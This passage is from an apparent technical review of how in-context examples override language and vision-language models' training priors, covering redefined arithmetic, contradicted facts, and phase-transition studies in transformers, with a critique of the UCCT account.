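Another demonstration uses two deliberately ambiguous examples, "33 - 27 = 60" and "11 - 9 = 20". Adding the numbers gives these results, but so does subtracting them and multiplying by ten. The test question that follows is 57 - 81 in Chang and colleagues (2025) and 15 - 8 in Chang (2026).

| Question | Model | Answer | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 - 81 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek | 138 | *a* + *b* |
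| 57 - 81 | GPT-4o | -240 | 10 × (*a* - *b*) |
| 57 - 81 | Claude 4 | 240 | 10 × the difference, ignoring its sign |
| 15 - 8 | GPT-4, Claude-3-Opus | 23 | *a* + *b* |
| 15 - 8 | GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini-1.5-Pro | 70 | 10 × (*a* - *b*), or an equivalent |

The 2025 question is more informative because its second number is larger than its first, so it separates models that keep the minus sign in the result from those that drop it. Both kinds of model would answer 70 to 15 - 8. A model that answers 70 still subtracts before multiplying, so it keeps more of the ordinary meaning of "-" than one that answers 23.

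Chang and colleagues took the 2025 split as validation of UCCT's claim that small differences matter near a critical threshold. A Bayesian choice among rules predicts the same split. Suppose one model gives addition prior odds of 55 to 45 over the times-ten rule, and another gives it 45 to 55. Both rules fit the examples perfectly, so the examples don't change the odds. If software always prints the most likely answer, the first model will output 23 and the second 70. Slightly different preferences learned in training are therefore enough to produce the split, even if neither model is near a phase transition.

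UCCT's first equation in 2025 already implies this. It uses the standard Bayesian calculation, averaging the probability of a response over possible patterns, each weighted by its probability given the prompt. The 2026 explanation is also close to the Bayesian one, since Chang writes that the outcome depends on the models' priors.

The UCCT scores for the competing rules do not independently explain the models' choices, because Chang and colleagues assign them in words, after seeing which rule each model chose. For instance, they give GPT-4o's rule a larger mismatch than Claude's, although both rules reproduce the two examples exactly.

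The accounts could differ on how a model divides probability between the two answers. If a model strictly follows the rule with the higher score, as the 2026 version of UCCT proposes, it should give nearly all its probability to one answer. Under a Bayesian mixture, the same model could instead give 23 a probability of 55% and 70 a probability of 45%. A single answer would not show this difference, but the answer probabilities or a hundred samples would. An even split would count against the strict rule, but a probability near 100% would fit both accounts, since a Bayesian prior can also be lopsided.

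Redefined arithmetic also allows a cleaner test of whether extra examples matter when they carry no evidence for either rule. The sum of two numbers equals ten times their difference whenever they are in the ratio 11 to 9, so an experimenter could add many examples such as "22 - 18 = 40" and "44 - 36 = 80" without favouring either rule. On the Bayesian account, these should leave the odds between the rules unchanged. A single example such as "8 - 2 = 10" should then nearly settle which rule applies, because the times-ten rule would give 60. If models moved steadily towards one rule as ambiguous examples were added, something other than how well each rule fits the examples would be influencing them.

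### Older tests of redefined symbols and number bases

Researchers had studied conflicts of this kind before UCCT, mostly by stating the new rule instead of showing it. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes results on 11 datasets from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models perform worse. One dataset redefines familiar symbols. A typical question redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The correct answer is 4, but larger models were more likely to keep the usual meaning and choose 3. McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes of inverse scaling, one of which is that models tend to repeat memorised sequences instead of following instructions in the prompt.

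This trend is the opposite of the minus-sign result, where the weakest model kept the usual meaning and the stronger ones abandoned it, and of the flipped-label results of Wei and colleagues, where larger models followed the examples more readily. The difference may come from how the models received the new rule. A single odd statement, such as "redefine π as 462", may be weak evidence to a model that mainly continues text, while several worked examples show what the continuation should look like. This is only a conjecture, since the tasks and models also differed.

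Later results give it some support. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on the contest's 11 tasks and found that performance on six of them fell with size at first and then recovered. With one worked example in the prompt, every task that had shown inverse scaling became U-shaped or flat. When intermediate reasoning steps were added too, performance on many of the U-shaped tasks rose with size throughout. The old finding that larger models keep using familiar meanings is therefore a poor guide to current models. But a worked example in the redefinition task has a different role from one in Chang's prompt. It shows the model that it should apply stated redefinitions, while the instruction still supplies the redefinition.

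Arithmetic in unusual number bases is a harder test. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked models to add two-digit numbers in bases such as nine. In base nine, 27 + 62 is 100, because the numbers are 25 and 56 in base ten and their sum, 81, is nine squared. GPT-4 was almost perfect in base ten but made far more errors in base nine, even though the prompt stated the base. Worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it, and their benefit had begun to level off by 16 examples.

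This result may not show that a strong prior can resist many examples, because a wrong answer in base nine can have two causes. A model that answers 89 has used base ten, as it would if the examples had not overridden its prior. A model that answers 101 may have adopted base nine and made a mistake in carrying. Reading a minus sign as plus requires the model to switch to a well-practised procedure, whereas base nine also requires it to carry out an unfamiliar one. Plain accuracy doesn't separate failures to switch from failures of execution, so it could level off even while more examples are still making the model more likely to use base nine.

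The choice of examples also matters. The sum 21 + 34 = 55 is correct in both base nine and base ten, because no column reaches nine. Only sums with a carry in base nine distinguish the two, so a prompt with 16 examples may contain considerably fewer than 16 that show which base is in use. The same caution applies to Chang and colleagues' study of bases 8, 9 and 10.

More recent work suggests that unfamiliar notation alone can lower accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025) tested whether models could still add two integers written in unfamiliar symbols. Including explicit rules in the prompt often lowered accuracy, sometimes by more than 50% relative to a prompt without them. Fine-tuning on ordinary sums greatly improved numerical addition but usually did not carry over to the symbolic version, while reinforcement learning carried over somewhat better. The paper concludes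 that models' addition often depends on familiar token patterns.

This helps explain why Chang's new-symbol control was so easy. The control replaced the operator but kept the digits, so the model could add as usual once it had identified the operation. The same explanation implies that adding a written rule to a prompt can do harm as well as help, so an experiment on overrides should test examples alone, the written rule alone, and both together.

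### What a better test would look like

A better experiment would use an operation that is unlikely to have a name or a familiar symbol, such as 2*a* + 3*b* - 1. The examples could be "7 - 4 = 25", "5 - 2 = 15" and "9 - 1 = 20", followed by "8 - 3 = ?". The new rule gives 24, ordinary subtraction gives 5 and addition gives 11, so the answer shows which rule the model used. The number 24 does not appear in the prompt, and no other rule with two coefficients and a constant fits all three examples. The experimenter should draw new coefficients for each item, because a model trained after the UCCT papers appeared may have seen "7 - 4 = 11" alongside its explanation.

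The same rules should appear with the minus sign and with a new symbol, and addition should go through both conditions as well.

| Symbol | Rule is addition | Rule is 2*a* + 3*b* - 1 |
|---|---|---|
| New symbol | Recognising a known operation | Learning a rule without a conflicting meaning |
| Minus sign | Switching between known operations | Learning a rule against a conflicting meaning |

Chang's demonstrations cover only the "addition" column. The other column is harder to interpret without its new-symbol condition, because even a perfect reasoner can't identify an arbitrary rule of this kind from one or two examples. If a model needs six examples to learn the rule with the new symbol and nine with the minus sign, only the three extra examples are needed to override the minus sign's old meaning.

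To find out what the examples have changed, the experimenter should follow them with the same question in different forms: "8 - 3 = ?", "What is 8 minus 3?" and a story in which someone has eight apples and gives away three. Each form should go in a separate prompt with the same examples, so that an earlier answer can't serve as another example. If the model answers 24 to the first and 5 to the other two, it has changed only how it interprets the symbol. If it also answers 24 to the question in words, it has extended the new rule to the word "minus", which is a broader override. If it answers 24 to all three, it may be applying the last rule it saw to any pair of numbers.

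The number of items matters as much as their design. With 200 independent items at each number of examples, the standard error of a 50% success rate is about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to show most of the curve's shape. The experimenter should separately count answers that match ordinary subtraction, the new rule, addition, or none of these. Answer probabilities, when available, are better than counts.

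Finally, the test should use current models, both with and without written reasoning. A model that can reason in writing may find the coefficients by solving three simultaneous equations, which is quite different from answering at once. The test should also check that even these models can do the underlying sums in the chosen notation. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning models that cannot compute an addition. Without that check, researchers could mistake a failure to calculate for continued use of the old rule.

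## Testing with contradicted facts

A model assigns much higher probabilities to some facts than to others. It might give Paris a probability of 99.9% as the capital of France, but give the right year for an obscure election only 40%. Tests with facts can therefore compare strong priors with weak ones, which is hard to do with the minus sign alone. But most of these tests put a single false statement in the prompt, and a model can give the false answer simply by copying it.

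### Stating a falsehood or showing a rule

| Kind of prompt | Prompt | Answer if the prior wins | Answer if the prompt wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by | Apple | Google |
| Demonstration | The capital of Turkey is Istanbul. The capital of Brazil is São Paulo. The capital of Canada is | Ottawa | Toronto |

The iPhone prompt, from *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), already contains the word "Google", so the model only has to repeat it. In the invented prompt about capitals, every answer is the country's largest city. "Toronto" doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model has to find the rule and apply it to Canada.

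Only a test that uses demonstrations can show an override, because the model must apply what the examples show to a new case. A test that uses assertions measures deference to context, meaning how readily a model repeats a claim from its prompt. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used demonstrations, so its results bear directly on whether examples can override training. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024), and Ortu and colleagues used assertions. Their results can show how the strength of a prior affects deference, but not how many examples it takes to override that prior.

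### Pictures that conflict with what a model learned

Wang and colleagues tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text. When shown a three-legged peacock and asked how many legs are visible, these models often answer 2. They may be unable to count the legs, or what they learned about birds may outweigh what is in the picture. If a few examples with other animals correct the answer, the models could probably already count.

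The researchers used five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, judging which way an object faces, and judging where one object is relative to another. Each task had ordinary pictures, where the usual answer is correct, and conflicting ones, where it is wrong. They made each conflicting picture by having Google's Gemini model edit a single property, such as turning an octagonal stop sign into a diamond. Gemini also generated or redrew the ordinary pictures so that the two groups would not differ in style. Two annotators who did not know the intended answer labelled each picture, and the researchers kept it only if both gave that answer and found the picture clear. This left 510 of the 936 conflicting pictures, alongside 650 ordinary ones.

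Each prompt contained 0 to 32 examples, each with a picture, a question and the correct answer. Where possible, half the examples came from conflicting pictures, and the possible answers appeared about equally often. The team averaged the results over ten sets of examples. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from 0 to 16 examples for three sizes of Qwen3-VL.

| Task | 8B, conflicting | 8B, ordinary | 32B, conflicting | 32B, ordinary | 235B, conflicting | 235B, ordinary |
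|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg count | +8.6 | 0 | +32.6 | -7.0 | +29.4 | -6.3 |
| Animal colour | +6.7 | +3.3 | +15.3 | -3.8 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Sign shape | +4.8 | +7.5 | +12.3 | 0 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction | -11.5 | +0.5 | +21.0 | -0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Relative position | -3.4 | +7.8 | +5.2 | -0.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |

The examples helped the two larger models almost only on conflicting pictures. Across all tasks, the 235-billion-parameter model gained 27.2 points on conflicting pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones, while the 32-billion-parameter model gained 15.1 on conflicting pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The 8-billion-parameter model did not show this pattern, and on three tasks it did relatively better on the ordinary pictures. This matches the flipped-label results of 2023, in which larger models followed the examples more readily.

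The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain. For the 32-billion-parameter model on animal colour, the main breakdown gives a gain of 15.3 points on conflicting pictures, but an appendix reports a rise from 70.0% to 96.7%, or 26.7 points. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge a flaw in the direction task. Objects face up or down in all of its conflicting pictures and none of its ordinary ones, so the gain might reflect how rare those directions are in general.

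### More examples and larger models

Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples, and the larger Qwen3-VL models were still improving between 16 and 32 examples. At around 30 billion parameters, all five model families tested scored 9.7 to 30.3 points higher with 16 examples than with none, across both kinds of picture. Letting the models reason in writing before answering made no consistent difference.

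Some models got worse with many examples. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 improved with four examples, but its performance had declined by the time it was given 16. Wang and colleagues suggest that very long prompts degrade performance, since 16 or 32 examples with pictures can exceed 100,000 tokens. This explanation fits the decline better than the "over-baiting" that UCCT predicts, because the model got worse on ordinary pictures as well as conflicting ones. A model that had gone back to its prior should do well on ordinary pictures, where the prior is right.

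Leg counting is the most useful of the five tasks for judging overrides because the prior was strongest there. Without examples, Qwen3-VL 32B got only 4.2% of the conflicting leg counts right. It got about 61% of the conflicting pictures right across all five tasks, so in most cases there was little to override.

| Model | No examples | 16 examples | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 4.2% | 35.8% | -3.1 to -0.6 |
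| Gemma-4 31B | 21.3% | 70.1% | -1.3 to 0.9 |

Qwen and Gemma improved by similar amounts in log-odds (2.5 and 2.2, calculated here from the reported accuracies), although Gemma gained far more in percentage points. The two models therefore seem to have drawn similar amounts of evidence from the examples, and Gemma passed 50% mainly because it started closer. The gradual account predicts this result, but the comparison covers only two models, and two points per model cannot show the shape of the curve between them.

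The gain may also understate what a well-chosen example can do, because about half of the examples showed ordinary animals. A four-legged dog with the answer 4 fits both "count the legs" and "recall how many legs dogs have", so it doesn't show which task is meant. Accuracy also varied with the choice of examples. For Qwen3-VL 32B, leg-counting accuracy with 16 examples had a standard deviation of 14.6 points across the ten sets.

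### Ruling out format learning

Examples can raise accuracy just by showing a model how to phrase its answer. If that were the whole explanation, accuracy should also have risen on ordinary pictures, which came with the same questions and answer options. Qwen3-VL 32B got about 13% of those wrong without examples, so it had some room to improve. The answers were also balanced, so a model could not gain by picking whichever answer was most common in the prompt.

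Wang and colleagues then kept the number of examples at 16 and varied their content. These are the results for Qwen3-VL 32B on all the leg-counting pictures, both ordinary and conflicting.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Animals, with leg counts | 54.4% |
| Plain shapes, with counts | 43.5% |
| Animals, with colours | 34.6% |
| Traffic signs, with shapes | 25.2% |
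| Blank images, with leg counts | 28.4% |

Replacing the images with blank ones preserved the questions, answers and format but lowered accuracy, so format alone can't explain the gain. Shuffling the answers gave a similar result on simpler tasks with abstract shapes. With 32 shuffled examples, the 235-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 57.5%, while the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy barely changed. The small model seems to have made little use of the pairing between pictures and answers.

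Prompts with counted plain shapes, such as circles, produced about half of the full gain, even though they contradict nothing a model knows about animals. So the examples helped partly by showing the model that the task was to count what is visible. This is task recognition, which doesn't require examples that contradict a remembered fact.

A further test supports this reading. When the prompt contained no examples, putting a sentence such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before the question lowered accuracy from 33.0% to 28.9%. Adding 16 examples raised accuracy about as much with that sentence (22.1 points) as without it (20.7 points).

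Examples did not reliably help when models were bad at the task itself. Wang and colleagues asked models to count 8 to 16 plain shapes, where no prior about animals could interfere. The effect of examples varied with the number of shapes, and for some numbers, such as 10 and 15, accuracy was lower than with no examples. The models seem to have used examples to select an ability they already had, rather than to learn a new one.

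### Measuring the strength of the prior

The most direct measurements of prior strength come from assertion tests. Wu and colleagues asked six models from 2024 about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places, using 1,294 questions. They asked each question once alone and again with a document in which they had altered the answer. When a model was right on its own and the document was wrong, the rate at which it gave the document's answer ranged from 31.3% for Claude Opus to 62.6% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4o's rate was 60.8%.

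Wu and colleagues measured a model's prior confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer it gave without a document. These probabilities were available for only three of the models. They sorted the answers into ten bands of confidence and fitted a straight line to the rate at which the model preferred the document. The slopes ranged from -0.1 to -0.45, so a rise of ten percentage points in confidence lowered that rate by 1 to 4.5 percentage points.

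Models also generally followed a document less often the larger its error was. The researchers multiplied numbers by anything from 0.1 to 10, moved dates by up to about a century, and replaced names with similar or absurd ones. Asked when a congressman became chairman of a House committee, GPT-4o answered 1975 on its own. It accepted a document that gave 1965, but stuck to 1975 when the document gave 1899. On the gradual account, 1899 has a lower prior probability than 1965, so an otherwise identical document leaves it less probable.

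These rates also depend on the instructions. The standard prompt included an instruction to use the document, which favours deference. GPT-4 followed the document less often with a looser prompt that invited it to use its own judgement, and its confidence had more effect on whether it did.

Du and colleagues took a different approach and measured how far a passage changes the whole set of answer probabilities. For a passage c and a question q, the persuasion score is

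ψ = Σ p(a | c, q) log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers a, and p(a | q) averages over the passages that could precede the question. A score of zero means the passage changed nothing. The susceptibility score of a person, place or other named thing is the average persuasion score over many passages. It shows how easily context can move the model's answers about that thing.

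Neither score measures whether a passage overrides what the model learned in training. If two answers start at 50% each and a passage raises one to 99%, the persuasion score is 0.64 whether that answer is true or false. A passage that confirms the model's prior can therefore score as highly as one that contradicts it.

Du and colleagues calculated these scores for 122 kinds of question and six Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real names were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 open questions. The difference generally grew with model size and did not appear in the smallest model. Susceptibility also fell as a name and its correct answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the correlation was weak (-0.23). The clearest pattern was that answers about common names were seldom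 easy to change, whereas answers about rare names could be easy or hard to change. Du and colleagues describe this decline in the highest scores as possibly linear in the logarithm of the frequency.

In both studies, models defer to the context less as their prior strengthens, and the measured decline is gradual. Neither study reports a confidence level at which deference suddenly stops, but neither tested for one, and averaging over many questions could hide it.

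Percentages also obscure differences among the strongest priors. In ClashEval, confidences of 99% and 99.99% fall into the same band, although they differ by 4.6 in log-odds, more than the 4.39 between a 10% and a 90% chance of following the examples. A model's answer to 8 - 3 would fall in this top band, so the study provides the least information about priors as strong as those in the arithmetic tests.

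### Recall and copying inside the model

Ortu and colleagues traced what happens inside a network when a prompt contradicts a fact learned in training. They used 10,000 prompts like the iPhone one, mainly with GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. GPT-2 small gave the false word a higher probability than the true one in 96% of cases. The larger Pythia-6.9B did so in about 70%.

With the logit lens, the researchers measured how much each part of GPT-2 added to the scores of the true and false words. The early layers hardly affected the outcome. Most of the difference came from attention heads in the later layers, several of which copied the false word forward. Two other heads accounted for almost 70% of the opposing effect, which favored the true word. They attended to the false word, "Google", and lowered its score rather than promoting the true word, "Apple". When the researchers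 multiplied these two heads' attention to the false word by five, the true answer won in about 50% of cases instead of 4%.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the work in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and found a fault in the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement, but only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 met that condition. The figure of 96% therefore includes many facts that the model did not reliably produce even without the false statement. The main findings about attention heads held up after Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts properly.

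The results held up less well in a newer model and with different wording. In Llama 3.1 8B, one head strongly promoted the false word, but support for the true word came from many heads. The team also replaced the repeated sentence with a question, "What company developed iPhone?", and the false word's score dropped markedly. So much of the original effect seems to come from the model completing a sentence it has just read rather than accepting a new rule.

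Ortu and colleagues also found that models chose the true word more often when the two words were similar in meaning. Pythia-6.9B chose it almost 45% of the time for very similar words, compared with about 30% overall. But in ClashEval, models accepted errors more often when they were close to the truth. The two studies used models and prompts that differ too much for us to explain the conflict confidently. The conflict is still a problem for UCCT, which treats distance from the prior as a single quantity, mismatch, and claims that more of it always makes the prior harder to displace.

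Demonstrations may instead work by changing what the model attends to. In the vision models, Wang and colleagues found that 16 examples shifted attention away from parts of the image that identified the animal and towards parts that showed its legs. When they blocked the identifying parts and gave no examples, leg-counting accuracy in Qwen3-VL 32B rose from 32.1% to 46.3%, whereas blocking the same number of random parts lowered it to 28.2%. Weakening the prior therefore had much the same effect as supplying examples, as would be expected if the prior and the examples compete on one scale.

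The network's final step puts them on one scale. The log-odds of "Google" against "Apple" equal the difference between the two words' final scores, and every layer adds something to those scores. One word can therefore overtake the other without a threshold at which the process changes. But the earlier layers are not simple sums, so an abrupt change could arise there.

### What carries over to arithmetic

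The evidence about facts gives good support to the arithmetic claim that a stronger prior is harder to displace. It gives much less support to the claim that two examples are enough, because an assertion test has no series of examples to count. GPT-2 small's tendency to repeat "Google" also adds to the doubt about the arithmetic prompt whose answer, 11, a model could copy.

The vision study is closer to the arithmetic tests, but its examples encourage the model to take the question literally and count the legs in the picture. The altered minus sign instead requires the model to abandon the ordinary meaning of the question. The vision results therefore show that examples can stop a model from relying on a habit, which may be easier than getting it to adopt a false rule.

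The prompt about capitals would be a closer match. An experimenter could choose countries whose capitals a model knows with very different levels of confidence, measure each prior in log-odds, and add examples one at a time. The model would also have to be able to name each country's largest city when asked directly, since it can't answer "Toronto" under the new rule without knowing that Toronto is Canada's largest city.

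## What measured transitions in transformers look like

The tests described so far used finished models whose training data the experimenters did not control. Other researchers have trained small transformers on artificial tasks, so they can vary one property of the training data, repeat the training at several scales and check whether a change gets sharper with scale. Their results are the best standard available for judging a claim about phase transitions. Most of these results concern what a model learns in training, and only a few show how a finished model's behavior changes as its prompt gets longer.

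### Memorising tasks or inferring new ones

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression. Each prompt contains up to 16 examples, each pairing a list of eight numbers, x, with an output, y. The output is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, plus noise. The weights define the task and stay the same throughout a prompt, so a model can work them out from the examples.

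The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks and built every training prompt from one of them. This leaves a model with two good strategies. One is to memorise the training tasks and average their predictions, weighting each task by how well it fits the examples. This is the best strategy for tasks in the set, but it does badly on new ones. The other is to estimate the regression weights from the examples alone with ridge regression, which is the best strategy for new tasks. Both strategies have exact formulas, so the researchers could measure how close a transformer's predictions came to each.

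With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorising strategy. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than memorising would allow. This change was smooth when the amount of training was held fixed.

Evidence for a sharper transition came from doubling and then quadrupling the number of training prompts per task. Below about 16,000 tasks, the extra training moved the model's predictions towards memorising. Above about 33,000 tasks, it moved them towards ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. More training therefore moves the two ends of the curve further apart and makes the crossover between them steeper. Raventós and colleagues infer that the crossover would become a true phase transition with unlimited training prompts per task.

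Physicists call this kind of comparison finite-size scaling, and nobody has done the equivalent for UCCT. The result is still an extrapolation from a fourfold range of training data. In a further check, training smaller transformers for four times as long did not move the threshold.

The threshold also rose with the number of input dimensions. The last column is calculated from the reported thresholds.

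| Input dimensions | Threshold (training tasks) | Tasks per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 16,000 | about 2,000 |
| 16 | about 33,000 | about 2,000 |
| 32 | about 66,000 | about 2,000 |

These results also limit the Bayesian account of in-context learning. A model that applied Bayes' rule with its training tasks as the prior would memorise those tasks no matter how many there were. Above the threshold, the transformers instead behaved as if their prior covered every possible task.

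### A transition that is exact in a limit

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar transition mathematically for linear attention, a simplified transformer component that combines information across examples but leaves out the normalisation step and the feed-forward layers. Its prediction depends mainly on the average of y times x over the examples, multiplied by a matrix learned in training. Training then becomes a large regression problem that can be solved on paper.

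Their measure of task diversity is

κ = T/d

where T is the number of distinct training tasks and d is the number of input dimensions. They let d grow without limit while κ stays fixed. The number of examples per prompt, k, grows in proportion to d, and the number of training prompts, n, in proportion to d². These rates match what the model has to estimate, since each task has d weights and the learned matrix has about d² entries.

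The order parameter is the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. A large gap is a sign of memorising. The formula becomes simple in a second limit, where k/d and n/d² also grow without bound and their ratio stays fixed:

gap = (1 - κ) × (1 + cv/(1 + v)) when κ < 1

gap = 0 when κ > 1

Here v is the variance of the noise and c is n/d² divided by k/d. Without noise, the gap is 0.5 at κ = 0.5, 0.1 at κ = 0.9, and zero from κ = 1 onwards. The gap is continuous, but its slope changes abruptly from -1 to 0 at κ = 1, which makes this a phase transition in the physicists' sense.

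The kink occurs where the number of training tasks equals the number of dimensions, because the tasks then cover every direction in the space. With half as many tasks as dimensions, half the directions are uncovered, and the model learns nothing about how to handle them. In the noiseless case, the gap equals the fraction of directions left uncovered.

The second limit is essential because, if the prompts contain only a moderate number of examples per dimension, the gap falls smoothly even in an infinitely large model. At high κ, it then shrinks in proportion to 1/κ. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic rather than proved, although simulations with 100 to 140 dimensions agreed with it.

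Lu and colleagues then trained full transformers with 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The three curves roughly coincided when plotted against κ, and the gap approached zero a little below κ = 1. This supports κ as the right control parameter, but it does not show that the transition sharpens as the dimension grows, because the curves would then have become steeper.

The thresholds in the two studies are also very far apart. Raventós and colleagues measured theirs near κ = 2,000. Their transformers saw at least 128 million training prompts, while Lu and colleagues trained theirs on 4,000 to 64,000 in this test. Larger networks with more training can probably memorise far more tasks, and Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging their small model raised the threshold. They also defined the threshold differently, as the point where extra training stops favouring memorisation. The theory therefore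 explains why such a transition can exist, but it doesn't predict where it will occur in a particular transformer.

*From Approximation to Emergence* treats the linear-attention result as a clean case of emergence because it is based on a mathematical limit rather than a jump in a benchmark score. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, the 2025 paper mentioned at the start, finds that the transition still occurs when the tasks are structured so that some directions are more common than others.

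### Training on part of the task space

In both of those studies, the training tasks came from the whole range of possible tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) restricted that range. Each task was a direction in ten-dimensional space, and the training tasks all lay within a certain angle of one pole, like the places on Earth within a given distance of the North Pole. An angle of 180° covers the whole sphere.

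Transformers trained with angles below about 120° handled new tasks inside the training region but did much worse outside it. Those trained with wider angles did about equally well everywhere. Noise moved this change to about 135°. The training angles were 15° apart, which is too coarse to tell how abrupt the change is on a finer scale.

A strict Bayesian whose prior gives zero probability to every task outside the region could not do this, because the log-odds of such a task start at minus infinity and no number of examples can raise them. Outside the region, the transformers outperformed the best Bayesian predictor, and some did so even when trained on angles as narrow as 45°. A model may therefore be able to learn a rule from examples even if the rule was absent from training, provided the training tasks were varied enough. This is encouraging for tests with invented rules such as 2*a*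 + 3*b* - 1, but the result comes from linear functions, which are much more alike than the tasks in ordinary text.

Training on a narrow region also had an advantage when the prompt held only a few examples. The strong prior it gave models helped them beat ordinary least squares, a standard regression method with no prior, on tasks from that region. With many examples, the prior hurt performance, and the model trained on the narrowest region did worse than least squares.

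Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models to map how the angle interacts with the number of training tasks, which ran from 4 to 2,048. Their phase diagram has three regions. In the first, models succeed only on the tasks they were trained on. In the second, they also succeed on new tasks from the part of the sphere used in training, and in the third they succeed on tasks from the whole sphere. The researchers counted a loss below 0.01 as success. A cutoff like this would produce a boundary even if the loss changed smoothly, so the diagram shows where models succeed but not whether the change at the boundary is a true transition.

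### Loss against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* proposes a reason why a model memorises or generalises. It tests transformers on linear regression, classification, and estimating the mix of colours in an urn from balls drawn from it. In all three tasks, the transformers behaved like a memorising predictor, a generalising predictor, or something in between.

The explanation is a trade-off between fit and complexity. Memorising fits the training data better but is more complex, because the model has to store every task. Adding tasks increases that complexity, while more training gives more weight to the better fit. The paper expresses this trade-off as a Bayesian calculation in which training changes the probability of each predictor, and the model's output is the average of the predictors' outputs, weighted by those probabilities. With three fitted parameters,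 the calculation matched the transformers' outputs almost perfectly, including under conditions not used to fit the parameters.

The non-Bayesian behaviour that Raventós and colleagues observed can be reconciled with a Bayesian account at a higher level. The transformers departed from a prior limited to their training tasks, but they may have been weighing that prior against a simpler and broader one.

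It also raises a doubt about the threshold. At intermediate levels of diversity, models first generalise and then, with more training, begin to memorise. The training time before memorisation begins grows faster than the number of tasks. A model above the threshold might therefore not have trained long enough to memorise. The longer runs by Raventós and colleagues are evidence against this, but only up to the length they tested.

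Like the belief dynamics model, such a weighted average can also produce a sharp-looking boundary without a discontinuity.

Researchers in this field began to talk of phases when studying how one mechanism, the induction head, forms during training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) drew attention to the abrupt appearance of these heads, which copy earlier patterns. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes them as emerging at around the same time as a notable phase change in the training loss. In this usage, a phase change is a short period of training in which the loss curve bends.

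### Why a training threshold does not settle the prompt question

Task diversity in training determines which kind of learner a model becomes. In the regression experiments, the formulas for the two strategies describe how each kind of learner responds to one more example.

Take a model that has memorised its training tasks. Under the memorising formula, each example changes the log-odds of task A against task B by

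[(B's error)² - (A's error)²] / 2v

where an error is the distance between a task's prediction and the actual y. With the noise variance of 0.25 that Raventós and colleagues used, an example that A misses by 0.5 and B misses by 1.5 adds 4 to the log-odds. That is nearly enough to take A from 10% to 90% in one step, yet the evidence simply adds up. Ridge regression also revises its estimate with every example, without a critical number at which it switches to another rule.

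So a model from either side of a real phase transition in training can still accumulate evidence gradually within a prompt. The training results don't support UCCT without evidence that something similar happens when only the prompt changes. The exact result is especially hard to apply to the arithmetic demonstrations, which used two examples, because its kink appears only when each prompt contains far more examples than there are dimensions.

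### Familiar words on an arbitrary graph

*ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a scaling analysis within a prompt. The researchers assigned common words such as "apple" and "bird" to random positions on a graph, for example a four-by-four grid, so the layout was unrelated to the words' meanings. They then took a random walk on the grid, moving to a neighbouring word at each step, and gave the resulting list of words to Llama-3.1-8B. Any neighbour of the last word is a good continuation.

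The score was the total probability that the model gave to valid neighbours. This avoids the distortion of right-or-wrong scoring.

As the list grew, the model's internal representations of the words took on the shape of the graph. With enough context, the words formed a recognisable grid when each word's average activation over the last 50 tokens was plotted along the two directions in which these averages varied most. In another test, with words arranged in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but on opposite sides by layer 26.

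Park and colleagues added up the squared distances between the representations of connected words, a sum called Dirichlet energy. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Plotted against the logarithm of the context length, accuracy rose slowly and then faster. Park and colleagues fitted a line to each part and took the point where the lines met as the transition. On larger grids, the transition came at longer contexts, following a power law in the grid's side length.

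Park and colleagues compare the change to percolation, the formation of a connected network as links appear at random. When links are few, the network consists of small clusters. Past a critical density, one cluster spans much of the network, and in an infinitely large network the size of that cluster has a kink at the critical point. They suggest that a model likewise must see enough of the graph's links before the graph's overall shape can emerge. They support this with a proof that, if the graph were still in pieces, the lowest-energy representations would show which piece each word belongs to but not how the pieces are laid out.

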